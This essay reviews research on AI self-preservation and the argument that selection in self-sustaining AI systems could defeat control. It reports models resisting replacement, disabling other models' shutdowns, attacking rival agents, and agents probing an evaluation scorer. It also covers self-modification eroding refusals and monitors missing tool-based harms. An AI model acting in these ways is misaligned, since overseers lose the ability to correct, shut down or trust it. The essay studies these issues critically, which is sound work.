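In Palisade's and Anthropic's tests, the model had a task that shutdown would interrupt. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested agents that had no task. The agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid, where moving used two units of energy and standing still used one. An agent that ran out of energy died. The researchers told the agents these rules, and that they could share energy, reproduce, or kill others and take their energy, but did not tell them to survive.

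In the harshest version, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o agents attacked in 83% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash agents in 50%, while agents running on the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku agents shared energy in 83% of trials. When Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

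Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression reflects genuine survival instincts, because it mostly disappeared when the model treated the situation as a game. But the model could equally be continuing whatever kind of story the prompt suggests, and stories about starvation contain more violence than stories about board games. The researchers themselves trace the behaviour to survival reasoning in human writing, and leave open whether the models have formed goals or only match patterns.

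The samples are also small. Every rate in these trials is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials under one framing and one of six under the other. If the framing made no difference, a gap that large would still appear by chance about 8% of the time.

A second experiment told the agents to fetch a treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the path was safe, all but one of the eight models complied every time. When they had to cross a poison zone that would soon kill them, compliance fell from 100% to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied in every trial, so the models that kept complying were mostly the more capable ones.

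Refusing to cross the poison doesn't clearly show that an agent put survival above its task. Even the models that always complied got only about half as far north as on the safe route, probably because the poison killed them on the way, so an agent that cared only about the treasure would also have had reason to stop at the edge.

### One upgrade, two roles

A model's behaviour in a dramatic story may depend heavily on the story. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) used a more ordinary setting and compared two answers from the same model. The model answers once as a system that a company already uses and might replace, and once as the proposed replacement. Both times it sees the same test scores, in which the replacement does up to five percentage points better on average. The researchers count a scenario as biased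 if the model recommends keeping the old system when it plays the old one, and installing the new system when it plays the new one.

Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models gave biased pairs of answers more than 40% of the time. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 78% for a version of Grok 4 that answers without extended reasoning. GPT-5.1 scored 20% and its successor GPT-5.2 scored 61%, so the bias does not necessarily fade as models improve.

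A model that simply argued for whichever role it was assigned would score 100% on this measure, even if it had no particular resistance to being replaced. Migliarini and colleagues therefore also asked each model to judge the same upgrade as an outsider. Across scenarios, the models' answers as the replacement matched their answers as an outsider fairly well, but in the most biased models, the answers as the existing system did not. This points to resistance to replacement in particular. However, the bias was strongest when the two systems scored within two points of each other, and in the model whose results they plot in detail, the outsider also preferred the old system when the gap was small. In those cases, the answers given as the replacement are the ones that look out of line.

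They then added different instructions to two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B model, one of which reasons at length before it answers. The table gives the share of biased pairs.

| Added instruction | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 33% |
| Be honest, helpful and harmless | 77% | 35% |
| This is an evaluation | 79% | 20% |
| Put the company's interests before your own | 48% | 27% |
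| Accept replacement | 32% | 3% |

General good advice had no effect. A direct order to accept replacement worked much better, but the standard version still gave biased answers in about a third of scenarios. The reasoning version also improved when it learned that it was taking a test, so some of its good scores may come from guessing what the testers wanted to see.

A low self-preservation score isn't always reassuring either. When Migliarini and colleagues described real models with their published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly every rival, including some with lower published scores than its own. A system that always agreed to be replaced would not give its operator honest advice about an upgrade.

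### Protecting other models

Kahn reports an experiment at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz whose results are hard to explain by instrumental convergence. The researchers asked one model to grade another's work or manage its files in cases where doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. All seven models they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, protected the other model at significant rates. When Gemini 3 Flash had worked well with the other model, it disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to take part and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

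Dawn Song, who led the research, said that the prompts did not stress the importance of any goal, so Google DeepMind's explanation for the earlier results doesn't fit. The other model's survival also did not help the grader with its task. Song's team does not know the cause, but its suggestions include role-play, patterns in the training data, and safety training that made the models' idea of harm too broad. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when another model was present and in 1% when it was alone. Because the behavior depended so much on another model's presence, it looks more like an imitation of loyalty than a calculation about goals, but it would make the system just as hard to switch off.

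In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, which is not evidence of a survival motive.

### Agents that change themselves

The models in all these tests stayed the same throughout. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) instead studied agents that learn from their own work, looking for harmful side effects, which they call *misevolution*. They examined four things that an agent can change: its model, memory, tools and workflow.

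A self-improving agent can change its model by retraining it. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a language model invents coding problems, tries to solve them, and learns from the results. Every Absolute-Zero model that researchers tested became less safe on standard tests of harmful requests, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the model every ten steps, its safety tended to decline as training went on. Another agent, which had taught itself to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and began to click on phishing sites that it had previously avoided.

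Memory can have a similar effect even when the weights stay fixed. A coding agent built on the large Qwen3-Coder model spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and writing down strategies that worked. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4% when it could read its notes. Reading many reminders of how to get things done may make an agent less inclined to refuse.

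In another test, a simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had linked refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed. The earlier formula for cumulative failure probability treats each modification as an independent risk, but here one bad lesson persisted and caused later failures.

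An agent's *workflow* is the sequence of steps it follows to produce an answer. An automatic optimiser revised a coding workflow over 20 rounds, and the final version drafts three answers and chooses among them. This helps with ordinary problems because the choice tends to favour the most detailed answer. For a harmful request, the most detailed answer may also be the most harmful, and refusals fell from 36% to 6%. This is a small example of selection producing a harmful change that no part of the process was designed to produce.

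Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for three of these changes. They gave the retrained model further safety training, told the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules, and told the workflow to consider safety when it combined answers.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe responses | above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
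| Memory | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

For memory and workflow, the remedy recovered only about a quarter of what the agent had lost. These were quick attempts, mostly a sentence or two in a prompt, so they show that a reminder does not fully repair the damage, but not that the damage is irreversible.

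The results for tools are harder to interpret. In one test, agents wrote a tool for one task and then reused it in a second task where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of these runs were unsafe. In another test, agents examined public software projects into which the researchers had inserted malicious code. Even the best model rejected only 7% of the projects, though a prompt to check for safety before adopting them raised that rate to 69%. This test measures a danger that self-improving agents would face rather than a loss of safety caused by self-improvement, because a model that can't spot malicious code has that weakness before it adopts its first tool.

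Some of the memory tests have a related limitation because the researchers wrote the memories by hand. Each of the 40 sets described past experiences in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. Leading models followed the shortcut in more than 60% of cases when given these memories, and never without them. The tests show that misleading memories can cause this behavior, but not how often an agent working alone would acquire them.

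### An agent and its unchanged twin

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) pairs each self-modifying agent with a twin that cannot modify itself. The twin is needed because the same agent may behave differently from one run to the next, so comparing an agent before and after self-modification can't by itself show that the changes caused a failure. Both agents work as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to emails, calendars, medical appointments and bank records. The self-modifying agent first completes tasks that put ordinary pressure on it to be quicker or more thorough, and it may rewrite its standing instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then block further changes and give both agents new tasks in which a habit from the earlier work could do harm. For example, gathering every relevant record is useful before a doctor's appointment but may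 be harmful when the next request comes from an employer.

The experiment used three recent models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. The evolving agents completed 47% of the new tasks, compared with 36% for their twins. They also failed on safety in 316 of 720 tests (44%), while their twins never did.

The method largely guarantees that contrast. An automated search repeatedly revised the tasks to find versions in which the evolving agent failed and its twin did not, so the zero for the twins was a condition for including a case and doesn't measure how safe they are. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting cases may not be typical, and compare the search to red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for failures.

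The results for all the task versions that the search tried are more informative. Out of 3,435 attempts each, the evolving agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and their twins 833 times (24%). Both failed in 591 cases, and only the evolving agent failed in 514. In the other 242 cases with a failure, only the twin failed, so the agent that had modified itself was the safer of the two. Das and colleagues calculate that chance would almost never produce so large a difference, but their calculation treats the attempts as independent, and many were revisions of the same task. The search was also looking for task versions on which the evolving agent would fail, so the difference in everyday use could be smaller than eight percentage points.

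Comparing the evolving agent with its twin also doesn't show which change caused the damage, because the two differ in everything the evolving agent has learned. To attribute the damage to one new tool, researchers would need a third agent that lacked only that tool. Das and colleagues leave this to future work.

Their study also tests a control method, a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning. After Kimi K2.5 had modified itself, its reasoning more often contained unsupported claims and plans to disclose sensitive information. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from changed tools. One agent had written a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default. An agent can use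 such a tool without any sign of trouble in its reasoning.

Both studies measured outcomes such as refusals, privacy and unauthorised actions. Neither tested whether agents resisted shutdown more after modifying themselves, and the models in the shutdown experiments did not modify themselves. Together, the experiments show that some models resist shutdown under certain instructions and that self-modification can weaken safeguards, but not whether self-modification makes models more likely to resist shutdown.

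### Beyond these tests

Every agent in these experiments ran on machines that people supplied, powered and repaired. The agents that came closest to a self-sustaining population were in a simpler version of Masumori and Ikegami's grid. They found food, reproduced without being told to, and multiplied exponentially over 200 steps. But the simulation supplied their food and bodies, and each offspring ran the same model under the same rules. Offspring could not inherit a better way of maintaining their hardware, because maintaining hardware was not part of the simulation.

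The experiments were also short. Shao and colleagues followed a workflow for 20 rounds, a memory for 100 and a model for 200 training steps. A system that modified itself once a day would make 200 changes in under seven months, but a 500-year safety guarantee would have to cover more than 180,000. We can't extend their curves that far, because one declined gradually and another stayed level before it collapsed.

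Few experiments have involved physical surroundings. Palisade tested a robot in December 2025, and Chin reports that it showed some resistance to shutdown, which instructions reduced but did not eliminate. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety in Embodied AI* that earlier surveys of AI safety mostly cover purely digital systems. In the experiments described here, the harm consisted of leaked records, dangerous code, threats in fictional emails and deaths on a simulated grid. None of them measured whether a system's effects on real air, water or soil changed as it modified itself.

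## Could selection cause the same harm without any goal of survival?

None of the agents in those experiments had to replace worn-out chips. The argument for substrate-needs convergence concerns only self-sufficient systems, which do have to replace them. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the theory, adds that these systems must last a long time.

### Petillo's nine steps

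The clearest short version is Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024). Petillo checked his summary with Ellen but takes no side on whether the argument is true. He tries to show only that it is plausible, although some of its proponents claim to have a proof. He imagines an AI system powerful enough to shape world events and maintain itself, and supposes that its makers have already given it good goals. The argument then runs as follows:

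1. No system, however intelligent, can completely sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on the world around it.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will therefore have effects that even the system cannot foresee.
3. As one of those effects, some newly learned or newly built parts will favour growth more than the system intended.
4. Selection favours these parts over parts that serve the system's original goals.
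5. Preserving the original goals against this pressure would take more control than any system can have.
6. The parts that best serve their own needs therefore replace the rest, in growing proportion.
7. Silicon machines and living things have incompatible physical needs.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The system therefore expands until it has destroyed all biological life as a side effect, whatever values it began with.

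Few people would dispute the first two steps, since every sensor misses something and every model simplifies. Petillo expects people to object mainly to the claims that some parts will come to favour growth, that control cannot keep up, and that machines have the advantage over living things. Readers who commented on his essay identified the fifth step, about control, as the crux. If a system could find and reverse every harmful variant, the later steps would never begin. The argument also depends heavily on the claim that physical needs are incompatible, which Petillo calls uncontroversial but which deserves more suspicion.

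The third step is plausible because a part can promote growth without having any goal, like the cooling settings that spread because plants using them broke down less often. Suppose the system also stores coolant in thousands of depots, some of which reorder when their tanks fall to 10,000 litres and others at 12,000. Depots that reorder at 12,000 run out less often and keep their machines running, so the system copies their setting. Producing the extra coolant then requires more chemical plants, power and mining.

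### How the world changes the code

In *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*, Ellen describes evolution as a feedback loop in which code has effects in the world, and those effects change which code exists later. He uses "code" for any stable configuration that can influence what the system builds next, which includes the exact shape of a nozzle in a chip plant as well as a line of software. A piece of code can persist by resisting damage, by keeping the machine that carries it running, or by being copied into other machines. In the example, the higher reorder level keeps machines running and also gets copied.

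Evolution needs a population. When a reader asked what it would mean for a single, unified AI system to evolve, Ellen replied that such a system is itself a population of parts. Hardware wears out, so the system must keep building replacements. The parts differ in what they store and how they are put together, and some last longer or get copied more than others. This provides variation, inheritance and unequal success inside one system, even if a single program directs all of it.

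A human body is also a population of cells, and Petillo compares the parts of an AI system that favour growth to cancers. The immune system suppresses most cancerous cells, but a few escape and kill their host. He leaves open whether an AI system would do better than a body because of its intelligence, or worse because of its size and complexity. One difference between the two strengthens his case. A tumour that kills its host dies too, and bodies have evolved defences against tumours. A variant that polluted the air people breathe might not harm the machines that carried it, in which case selection among the machines would produce no defence against it.

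The argument doesn't rely on copying errors, so it isn't answered by another reader's objection that computers already copy software perfectly, countless times a day, and that stray radiation won't make it evolve. A learning system keeps writing new code in response to what it senses and connecting old code in new ways. These changes come much faster than copying errors, and more of them work, because a random change to working code usually breaks it. Ellen adds that engineers who get stuck often try variations on a piece of hardware until one happens to work. A system that built its own hardware would presumably do the same, and might keep a design without knowing all its effects.

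Unlike copying errors, learning also gives the system a chance to record and test changes before they spread, because the system makes those changes itself.

### How strong would the selection be?

Anyone who denies that such a system would evolve, Ellen argues, must assume that not one of quadrillions of variants ever gains the slightest advantage. He is right that this is unbelievable. However, an advantage can be real and still too small to matter. Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) makes this point with Price's equation, a general formula from evolutionary biology:

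change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

In the depot example, relative fitness is how often the system copies a setting compared with the average, and the covariance measures how strongly copying is associated with a higher reorder level. Suppose half the depots reorder at 10,000 litres and half at 12,000, and the system copies the higher setting 3% more often. One round of copying raises the average from 11,000 litres to about 11,015. If the settings differed by only 20 litres and the advantage shrank in proportion, the change per round would be ten thousand times smaller.

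Yudkowsky concludes that competition for limited resources can produce complex adaptations only if the competitors differ substantially and pass on their characteristics accurately over many generations. New competitors must also frequently replace much of the population, and the same characteristics must keep helping competitors reproduce. Companies compete and go bankrupt, for example, but a spin-off may differ greatly from its parent, so improvements do not build up through inheritance.

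A self-sufficient AI system would meet some of these conditions easily, since it could copy code accurately and learning would supply plenty of variation. It is less clear that the same characteristics would keep helping. Ellen himself insists that no variant has a stable advantage, because its effects depend on the code around it and the state of the world. The sickle cell gene, for instance, protects people who carry one copy against malaria, which is no benefit where malaria is absent. If advantages among machines came and went like that, selection would favor different characteristics at different times. Ellen's conclusion requires some pressures that stay the same for a long time, and the most plausible is the hardware's need for energy and materials.

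Even steady selection pressure might not lead to unlimited growth. A depot benefits from storing more coolant only until the extra storage costs more than the stoppages it prevents. Petillo claims that a part focused entirely on growth has an advantage over one focused only partly on it, but elephants reproduce slowly and still survive alongside bacteria, which reproduce much faster.

But a disaster might not require any complex adaptation. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined tiny self-copying machines that stop only when a separate circuit shuts them off. Selection would have to act only once, because a single mutation that disabled the circuit in one machine would let its descendants multiply exponentially.

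### Competing agents

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made a better-known evolutionary argument about competition between whole AI agents in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). As Ellen summarises it, he argues that such agents would vary, pass on their characteristics and succeed at different rates, so selection would favour selfish ones.

This kind of selection could start much sooner than substrate-needs convergence. Companies could copy the agents that bring in the most money and drop the rest while people still ran every power station. But Hendrycks's argument depends more on competition. If one developer ran one system without rivals, there would be much less pressure towards selfishness, whereas Ellen expects selection to continue among that system's parts. Selection in Hendrycks's argument might eventually produce the kind of goal-directed system that Omohundro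 worried about, because a selfish agent pursues its own interests. In Ellen's argument, the coolant depots could keep expanding even if no agent had interests.

Ellen thinks Hendrycks is roughly right but has missed part of the problem. If so, making every agent unselfish would not be enough to prevent the harm, because configurations in the hardware could still spread because of their physical effects.

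### Do different needs have to clash?

Ellen's standard example is silicon. It melts only above 1,400 °C, and finished chips run most efficiently in the cold, but people need to stay near room temperature all their lives. Roman Yen's *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of Landry's work for general readers, extends the contrast to chemistry in general. Carbon compounds generally react between −100 and 500 °C, and silica compounds between 500 and 3,000 °C. Oxygen and water keep people alive but corrode machines. Living things cannot eat or decompose the machines, so the materials would not return to the ecosystem.

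This shows that the needs are different, but not that they are incompatible. Factories already melt silicon in furnaces while people work in the same building. The heat is needed inside the furnace, and any that leaks out is wasted. Ellen accepts that temperature is easy to measure and control locally, and warns that this can make the example misleading. He expects the real trouble to come from innumerable subtler conditions that machines need and no controller tracks. He may be right, but he gives few examples, so this part of the argument is hard to check.

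Yen argues that even if engineers built the chips from carbon instead, machines and people would still compete for the same atoms, just as humans outcompeted chimpanzees despite being closely related to them. So people lose whether their needs differ from those of the machines or match them. That makes the conclusion harder to escape, but it also means that the conclusion depends less on chemistry than the silicon example suggests. It depends mostly on the assumption that a stronger party keeps expanding.

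Landry thinks that only a barrier between the two ecosystems could protect people, and that the machines would have to maintain it because people would lack the means. In Yen's account, the barrier must stay perfect forever, since a single pinhole could let through machines that multiply until they consume everything. This assumes that nothing, including the machines on the other side, could remove the ones that got through.

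Landry also sees no reason for the machines to maintain the barrier, because they would have no use for the physical labour, intelligence or reproduction that people could offer in exchange. A reader of Yen's summary objected that this only restates the ordinary alignment problem. If people have nothing to trade, an AI system will protect them only if its makers have built it to care about them, and Landry's economic argument doesn't show that this is impossible.

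One critic asked Ellen why the machines would stay on Earth when they could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen compared this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to agree to move to another island. A population of parts does not make decisions together. Leaving would take a lot of resources, so the parts that stayed would have an advantage, and a few decades of their growth could end human civilisation. This is a good answer if the parts are only loosely connected. But a system that could still coordinate its parts could also remove the ones that stayed. Ellen would deny that coordination could last, so the answer depends on the disputed step about control.

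The critic also suggested that machines and people might live in symbiosis, as many species do. According to Ellen, those partnerships are a poor guide because they joined organisms with similar chemistry. Once machines could supply all their own needs, an exchange with people would not help them persist.

The critic then brought up cows in India, which most Hindus don't eat although they could. Ellen replied that cows and people thrive in nearly the same conditions, that some people in India do slaughter cows, and that a few thousand years is a short time in human evolution. His most important point is that almost all machines would have to show restraint. A few people can break the taboo without wiping out cows, but a group of machines could build more machines from what it took, whereas a person who eats beef stops growing at adult size. Whether a few such groups would be fatal depends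 on how fast they grew and whether the other machines opposed them.

Petillo considers the more modest hope that expansion might stop before it reached the last pockets of life, where little would be left to gain. He thinks sceptics must explain why any part of the biosphere would remain off limits indefinitely. Cost partly explains this, since people have never bothered to farm Antarctica. But people need farmland, fresh water and a working atmosphere, so they would benefit little if machines left only the least useful places alone.

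### Would it take 768 generations?

Evolution by random mutation is slow enough that we can calculate roughly how slow. Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) gives the standard formula for how long a beneficial gene takes to spread through a whole population:

generations = 2 ln(*N*) / *s*

Here *N* is the size of the population and *s* is the gene's advantage. With 100,000 individuals and an advantage of 3%, the gene takes 2 × 11.51 / 0.03, or about 768 generations. In a population five times as large, it takes only 875, because the logarithm grows slowly. Reducing the advantage has a much larger effect. In a population of a million, a gene with a 1% advantage takes 2,763 generations.

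Most beneficial mutations never spread through the population. The chance that one does is about 2*s*, or 6% for an advantage of 3%. Yudkowsky estimates that a population of a million might wait a hundred generations for the same mutation to occur again. At those rates, one would take hold after about 1,700 generations on average. Yudkowsky acknowledges in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* that computer simulations failed to support his related argument about how much information evolution can maintain in a genome, but the figure of 768 does not depend on that argument.

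Ellen thinks such calculations are misleading for AI. Code can spread between existing machines without a new generation of hardware, as some genes spread between bacteria. New code is also not random, because a learning system can reuse pieces that have worked elsewhere. And the system would start with abilities taken from people, which evolved over billions of years.

Even if the formula did apply, it would not guarantee that selection is slow. For humans, 768 generations of 25 years take about 19,000 years, but machines that went through a generation every week would need less than 15 years. Ellen points out that hardware could be reproduced in weeks and code copied in milliseconds. But a generation of selection can take much longer than making a copy. If a variant makes pumps last 3% longer, its advantage appears only as pumps wear out. If the pumps last five years, 768 generations would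 take 3,840 years.

A variant with a very small advantage would take even longer to spread. Yudkowsky imagines a nanodevice that copies itself every 1,000 seconds and a variant that takes 999.99999 seconds, an advantage of one part in a hundred million. In a population of 100,000, the formula gives about 2.3 billion generations, or 73,000 years.

Deliberate copying could be much faster than any of this. Yudkowsky remarks that no fairy watches the gene pool and hands out promising genes to everyone. A self-improving system could do that with its own settings, by testing a new one at one depot this week and installing it at all the others next week. The changes that spread fastest would then be those the system chose to copy, and it could check them for harm first. It might still miss the harm if it looked only at how often machines stopped. Unnoticed physical differences would be harder to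 check, but they could spread only as fast as the system rebuilt its hardware.

One reader suspected the argument might hold only over infinite time. Petillo answered that the work he was summarising did not assume infinite time, but he gave no rate.

### Waste heat and melting lead

Ellen supports his limit of a few hundred years with one trend. He claims that technology's energy use has followed an exponential curve quite closely for about a thousand years. If that growth continued, he says, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. He does not show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct.

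People now use about 19 terawatts (TW) of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight. A warm body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The Earth's surface averages about 288 kelvin (15 °C), and lead melts at about 601 kelvin (327 °C). At lead's melting point, the Earth would radiate (601/288)⁴, or about 19, times as much heat as it does now. Sunlight would supply one of those 19 parts, so waste heat would have to supply the other 18, or about 2.15 million TW, which is roughly 113,000 times present energy use.

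| Growth in energy use per year | Years until the surface is 10 °C warmer | Years until lead melts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 300 | 510 |
| 3% | 230 | 390 |

The arithmetic therefore supports Ellen's figure if growth is about 3% a year. But melting lead is a strange threshold, because average warming of 10 °C would come more than 150 years earlier and would probably make much of the tropics unlivable for people.

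However, the claim about the past thousand years does not fit. If energy use had grown by 3% a year for that long, the whole world would have started with less than 3 watts, which is less than one person's body gives off. Even at 2.3%, it would have started with about 2,500 watts, roughly what one electric kettle uses. If about 300 million people each used 300 watts a thousand years ago, mostly by burning wood, growth since then has averaged about 0.5% a year. At that rate, lead would not melt for more than 2,000 years. Ellen's date depends on extrapolating from the rapid growth of the industrial era alone.

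The calculation also assumes that the growth rate stays constant, that all the heat is released at the Earth's surface, and that the atmosphere traps the same proportion of it as now. The extra energy would have to come from a source such as nuclear fusion, since solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. At 2.3% growth, energy use would pass the total sunlight the Earth absorbs after about 385 years, well before lead melted.

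Ordinary chips fail far below 327 °C, so selection for whatever keeps hardware running would act against letting the surface get that hot. It would not protect people from 10 °C of warming, though, because machines could tolerate that much more easily than people could.

Above all, this extrapolates the energy use of all technology, not AI specifically. The dates would be the same for a civilisation without computers whose energy use grew just as fast. To estimate the danger from a self-sufficient AI system, we would need to know how fast it would expand. If its energy use started at today's world total and grew by 10% a year, waste heat would warm the surface by 10 °C in about 72 years. If its energy use stayed level, the warming would never reach 10 °C.

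## Can error correction hold selection in check?

The argument for substrate-needs convergence depends on the fifth of Petillo's nine steps, the claim that keeping a system's parts working toward their original goals would take more control than any system can have. Ellen agrees with the critics of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* that this is the key step.

Petillo describes the shortfall as a difference in kind that no amount of extra intelligence would make up. This claim covers every possible system, but the argument about AI only requires it to hold for systems roughly the size of an industrial economy.

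### Is there a proof?

Petillo leaves the proof of this step outside the scope of his summary. When a reader asked for a link to it, Ellen didn't provide one. He asked whether people would recognise a proof in an unfamiliar formal language, citing Gödel's incompleteness theorems as a result that needed such a language. He saw no point in moving on to the formal version until people understood the argument's overall shape.

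Ellen's 2023 essay *The Control Problem* also leaves out formal reasoning, to keep it short. A reader of the essay on LessWrong asked where the promised logical necessity was. The reader saw value in the idea that machines' physical needs are a better guide to their long-run tendencies than their current purposes are, but thought the essay detracted from this idea by claiming to have shown that the control problem is unsolvable.

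Related work doesn't establish the fifth step. Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues, with evidence from several fields, that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. The fifth step does not follow from this, because incomplete control could still remove enough harmful variants to hold selection in check. *Limits to Control* describes the field as still aiming to discover and verify impossibility theorems.

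Ellen says Anders Sandberg was one of two people with the patience to work through the argument, over three long calls. Ellen doesn't say whether Sandberg came to accept the fifth step. Horizon Omega's reading list for the 2025 workshop included a forthcoming paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron.

Ellen told one critic that the burden of proof was on anyone who claims such a system could be safe. That is a reasonable rule for deciding whether to build one. But the fifth step is the claim that safety is impossible, and the lack of a proof of safety doesn't establish that.

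### Why Ellen expects correction to fail

If a cosmic ray flips a bit in a computer's memory, the computer can easily correct the error by comparing the bit with a stored copy. In *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, Ellen argues that errors in what a program does are much harder to correct. A developer might check the program's output against a list of forbidden words, but "kill bill" could refer to a film, to blocking a piece of legislation, or to murdering a man called Bill. Whether the phrase is an error depends on the context, and no list can cover every context.

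A neural network can also contain a hidden fault that appears only in response to a particular trigger, and Ellen points out that finding it may take an infeasible amount of computation. At the scale of mines, refineries and chip plants, there may be no single faulty part to find, because the harm comes from how thousands of parts interact.

Small gaps in the controller's knowledge of the world may also grow. Petillo contrasts gas in a closed container with three bodies orbiting one another. We can predict the pressure of the gas without following each atom, because the irregularities average out. With the three bodies, any small error in measuring their positions grows exponentially. Ellen thinks the real world contains enough processes like the three-body orbits to turn tiny effects into large ones.

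Ellen doubts that an AI system could avoid failure by devoting more of its computing power to monitoring, as one reader had suggested. Watching the side effects of one circuit takes many other circuits, which have side effects too. He argues that the number of possible interactions grows at least exponentially as the system adds components. Inspection also takes time, so the effects of new code may spread beyond reach before the inspection finishes. The system could not pause everything while it checked, because the inspecting code runs on the same hardware.

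The controller also has to learn and replace its worn-out parts, so it faces the same problem as the system it controls. If it needs a second controller, the second needs a third, and so on without end.

Finally, correction changes which variants survive. If the system removes every harmful variant it detects, the harmful variants left are the ones it can't detect. Ellen compares this to viruses, which stay small partly because smaller ones more often escape the immune system. He also predicts that selection would weaken the controls themselves, because a control that protects people but does nothing for the machines slows the machines' reproduction. In evolutionary terms, he says, the people who imposed such a control are the parasites, and the control acts like a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria.

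### How much removal is enough?

These reasons identify real pressures, but Ellen does not quantify them. A simple model can illustrate which quantities would matter, but it does not estimate them for any real system.

Suppose that in each round of copying, a harmful variant gains an advantage of *s* over its rivals, and the system then removes a fraction *d* of its copies. While the variant is rare, its numbers relative to its rivals change each round by a factor of

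(1 + *s*)(1 − *d*)

The harmful variant spreads only if its growth factor per round, multiplied by the fraction of copies the system misses, is greater than 1. With the 3% advantage from Yudkowsky's calculation, removing 3% of the copies each round is just enough to make the variant die out, because 1.03 × 0.97 = 0.9991, though it would take about 770 rounds to halve. If the system removed 10%, the variant would halve about every nine rounds. Even a variant that doubled every round would spread only if the system missed more than half of its copies.

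So Ellen has to show that harmful variants would almost entirely escape detection or grow very fast, not just that detection is incomplete. The monitor that Das and colleagues tested caught 55% of failures caused by changed tools, the type it caught least often. Flagging a harmful response doesn't remove the variant behind it, and the agents in that experiment hadn't been selected for evading the monitor, but 55% is still far above 3%.

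An average removal rate can be misleading, however. Suppose 100 harmful copies each have a 3% advantage. The system can detect 99 of them and removes a fifth of these each round, but it can never detect the last one or its descendants.

| Round | Detectable copies | Undetectable copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 14 | 1.3 | 16 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
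| 160 | 0 | 113 | 113 |

At first the system removes nearly 20% of all harmful copies per round, almost seven times the rate it needs. The controls seem to work for 30 rounds, but by round 160 there are more harmful copies than at the start, and the system can't detect any of them. To prevent this, it has to remove every harmful variant fast enough, not just the average one.

Delay also makes correction harder. If the system inspects only once every hundred rounds, each inspection has to remove about 95% of the copies of a variant with a 3% advantage per round to keep it from spreading. Checking software settings before copying them would avoid the delay, but unnoticed physical differences would still get through.

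Ellen's prediction that selection would weaken the controls fits the same model, with faultily inspected parts as one more kind of variant. If these parts multiply 3% faster than the others, the system has to find and repair about 3% of them each round to keep their share from growing. Ellen is probably right that selection would push toward weaker controls, but it doesn't follow that the controls would disappear.

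It is less clear how a variant could do serious harm and stay hidden. In the coolant example, the system might never work out which reorder level caused the extra production, but it would see production rising in its own records and could cap the total. A variant missed by an inspection of the code can still be detected through its effects. To be dangerous, it would have to do irreversible damage before anyone, or any part of the system, noticed those effects and responded. A poison that accumulates slowly and acts late could do this, but the condition is much narrower than being hard to find in the code.

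### Copies that vote

Stored information is much easier to protect than Ellen's list of problems might suggest. Suppose a system stores its goal in several places, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking up an error in any one round. The system then compares the copies, takes the majority version and restores the rest to match. With three copies, the vote fails only if at least two have errors in the same round. If errors occur independently with probability *p*, the chance of this is

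3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

or about 3 in a million. Adding copies reduces it steeply:

| Copies | Chance of failure per round | Chance of any failure in 500 years of daily rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 42% |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 0.2% |
| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 0.0006% |

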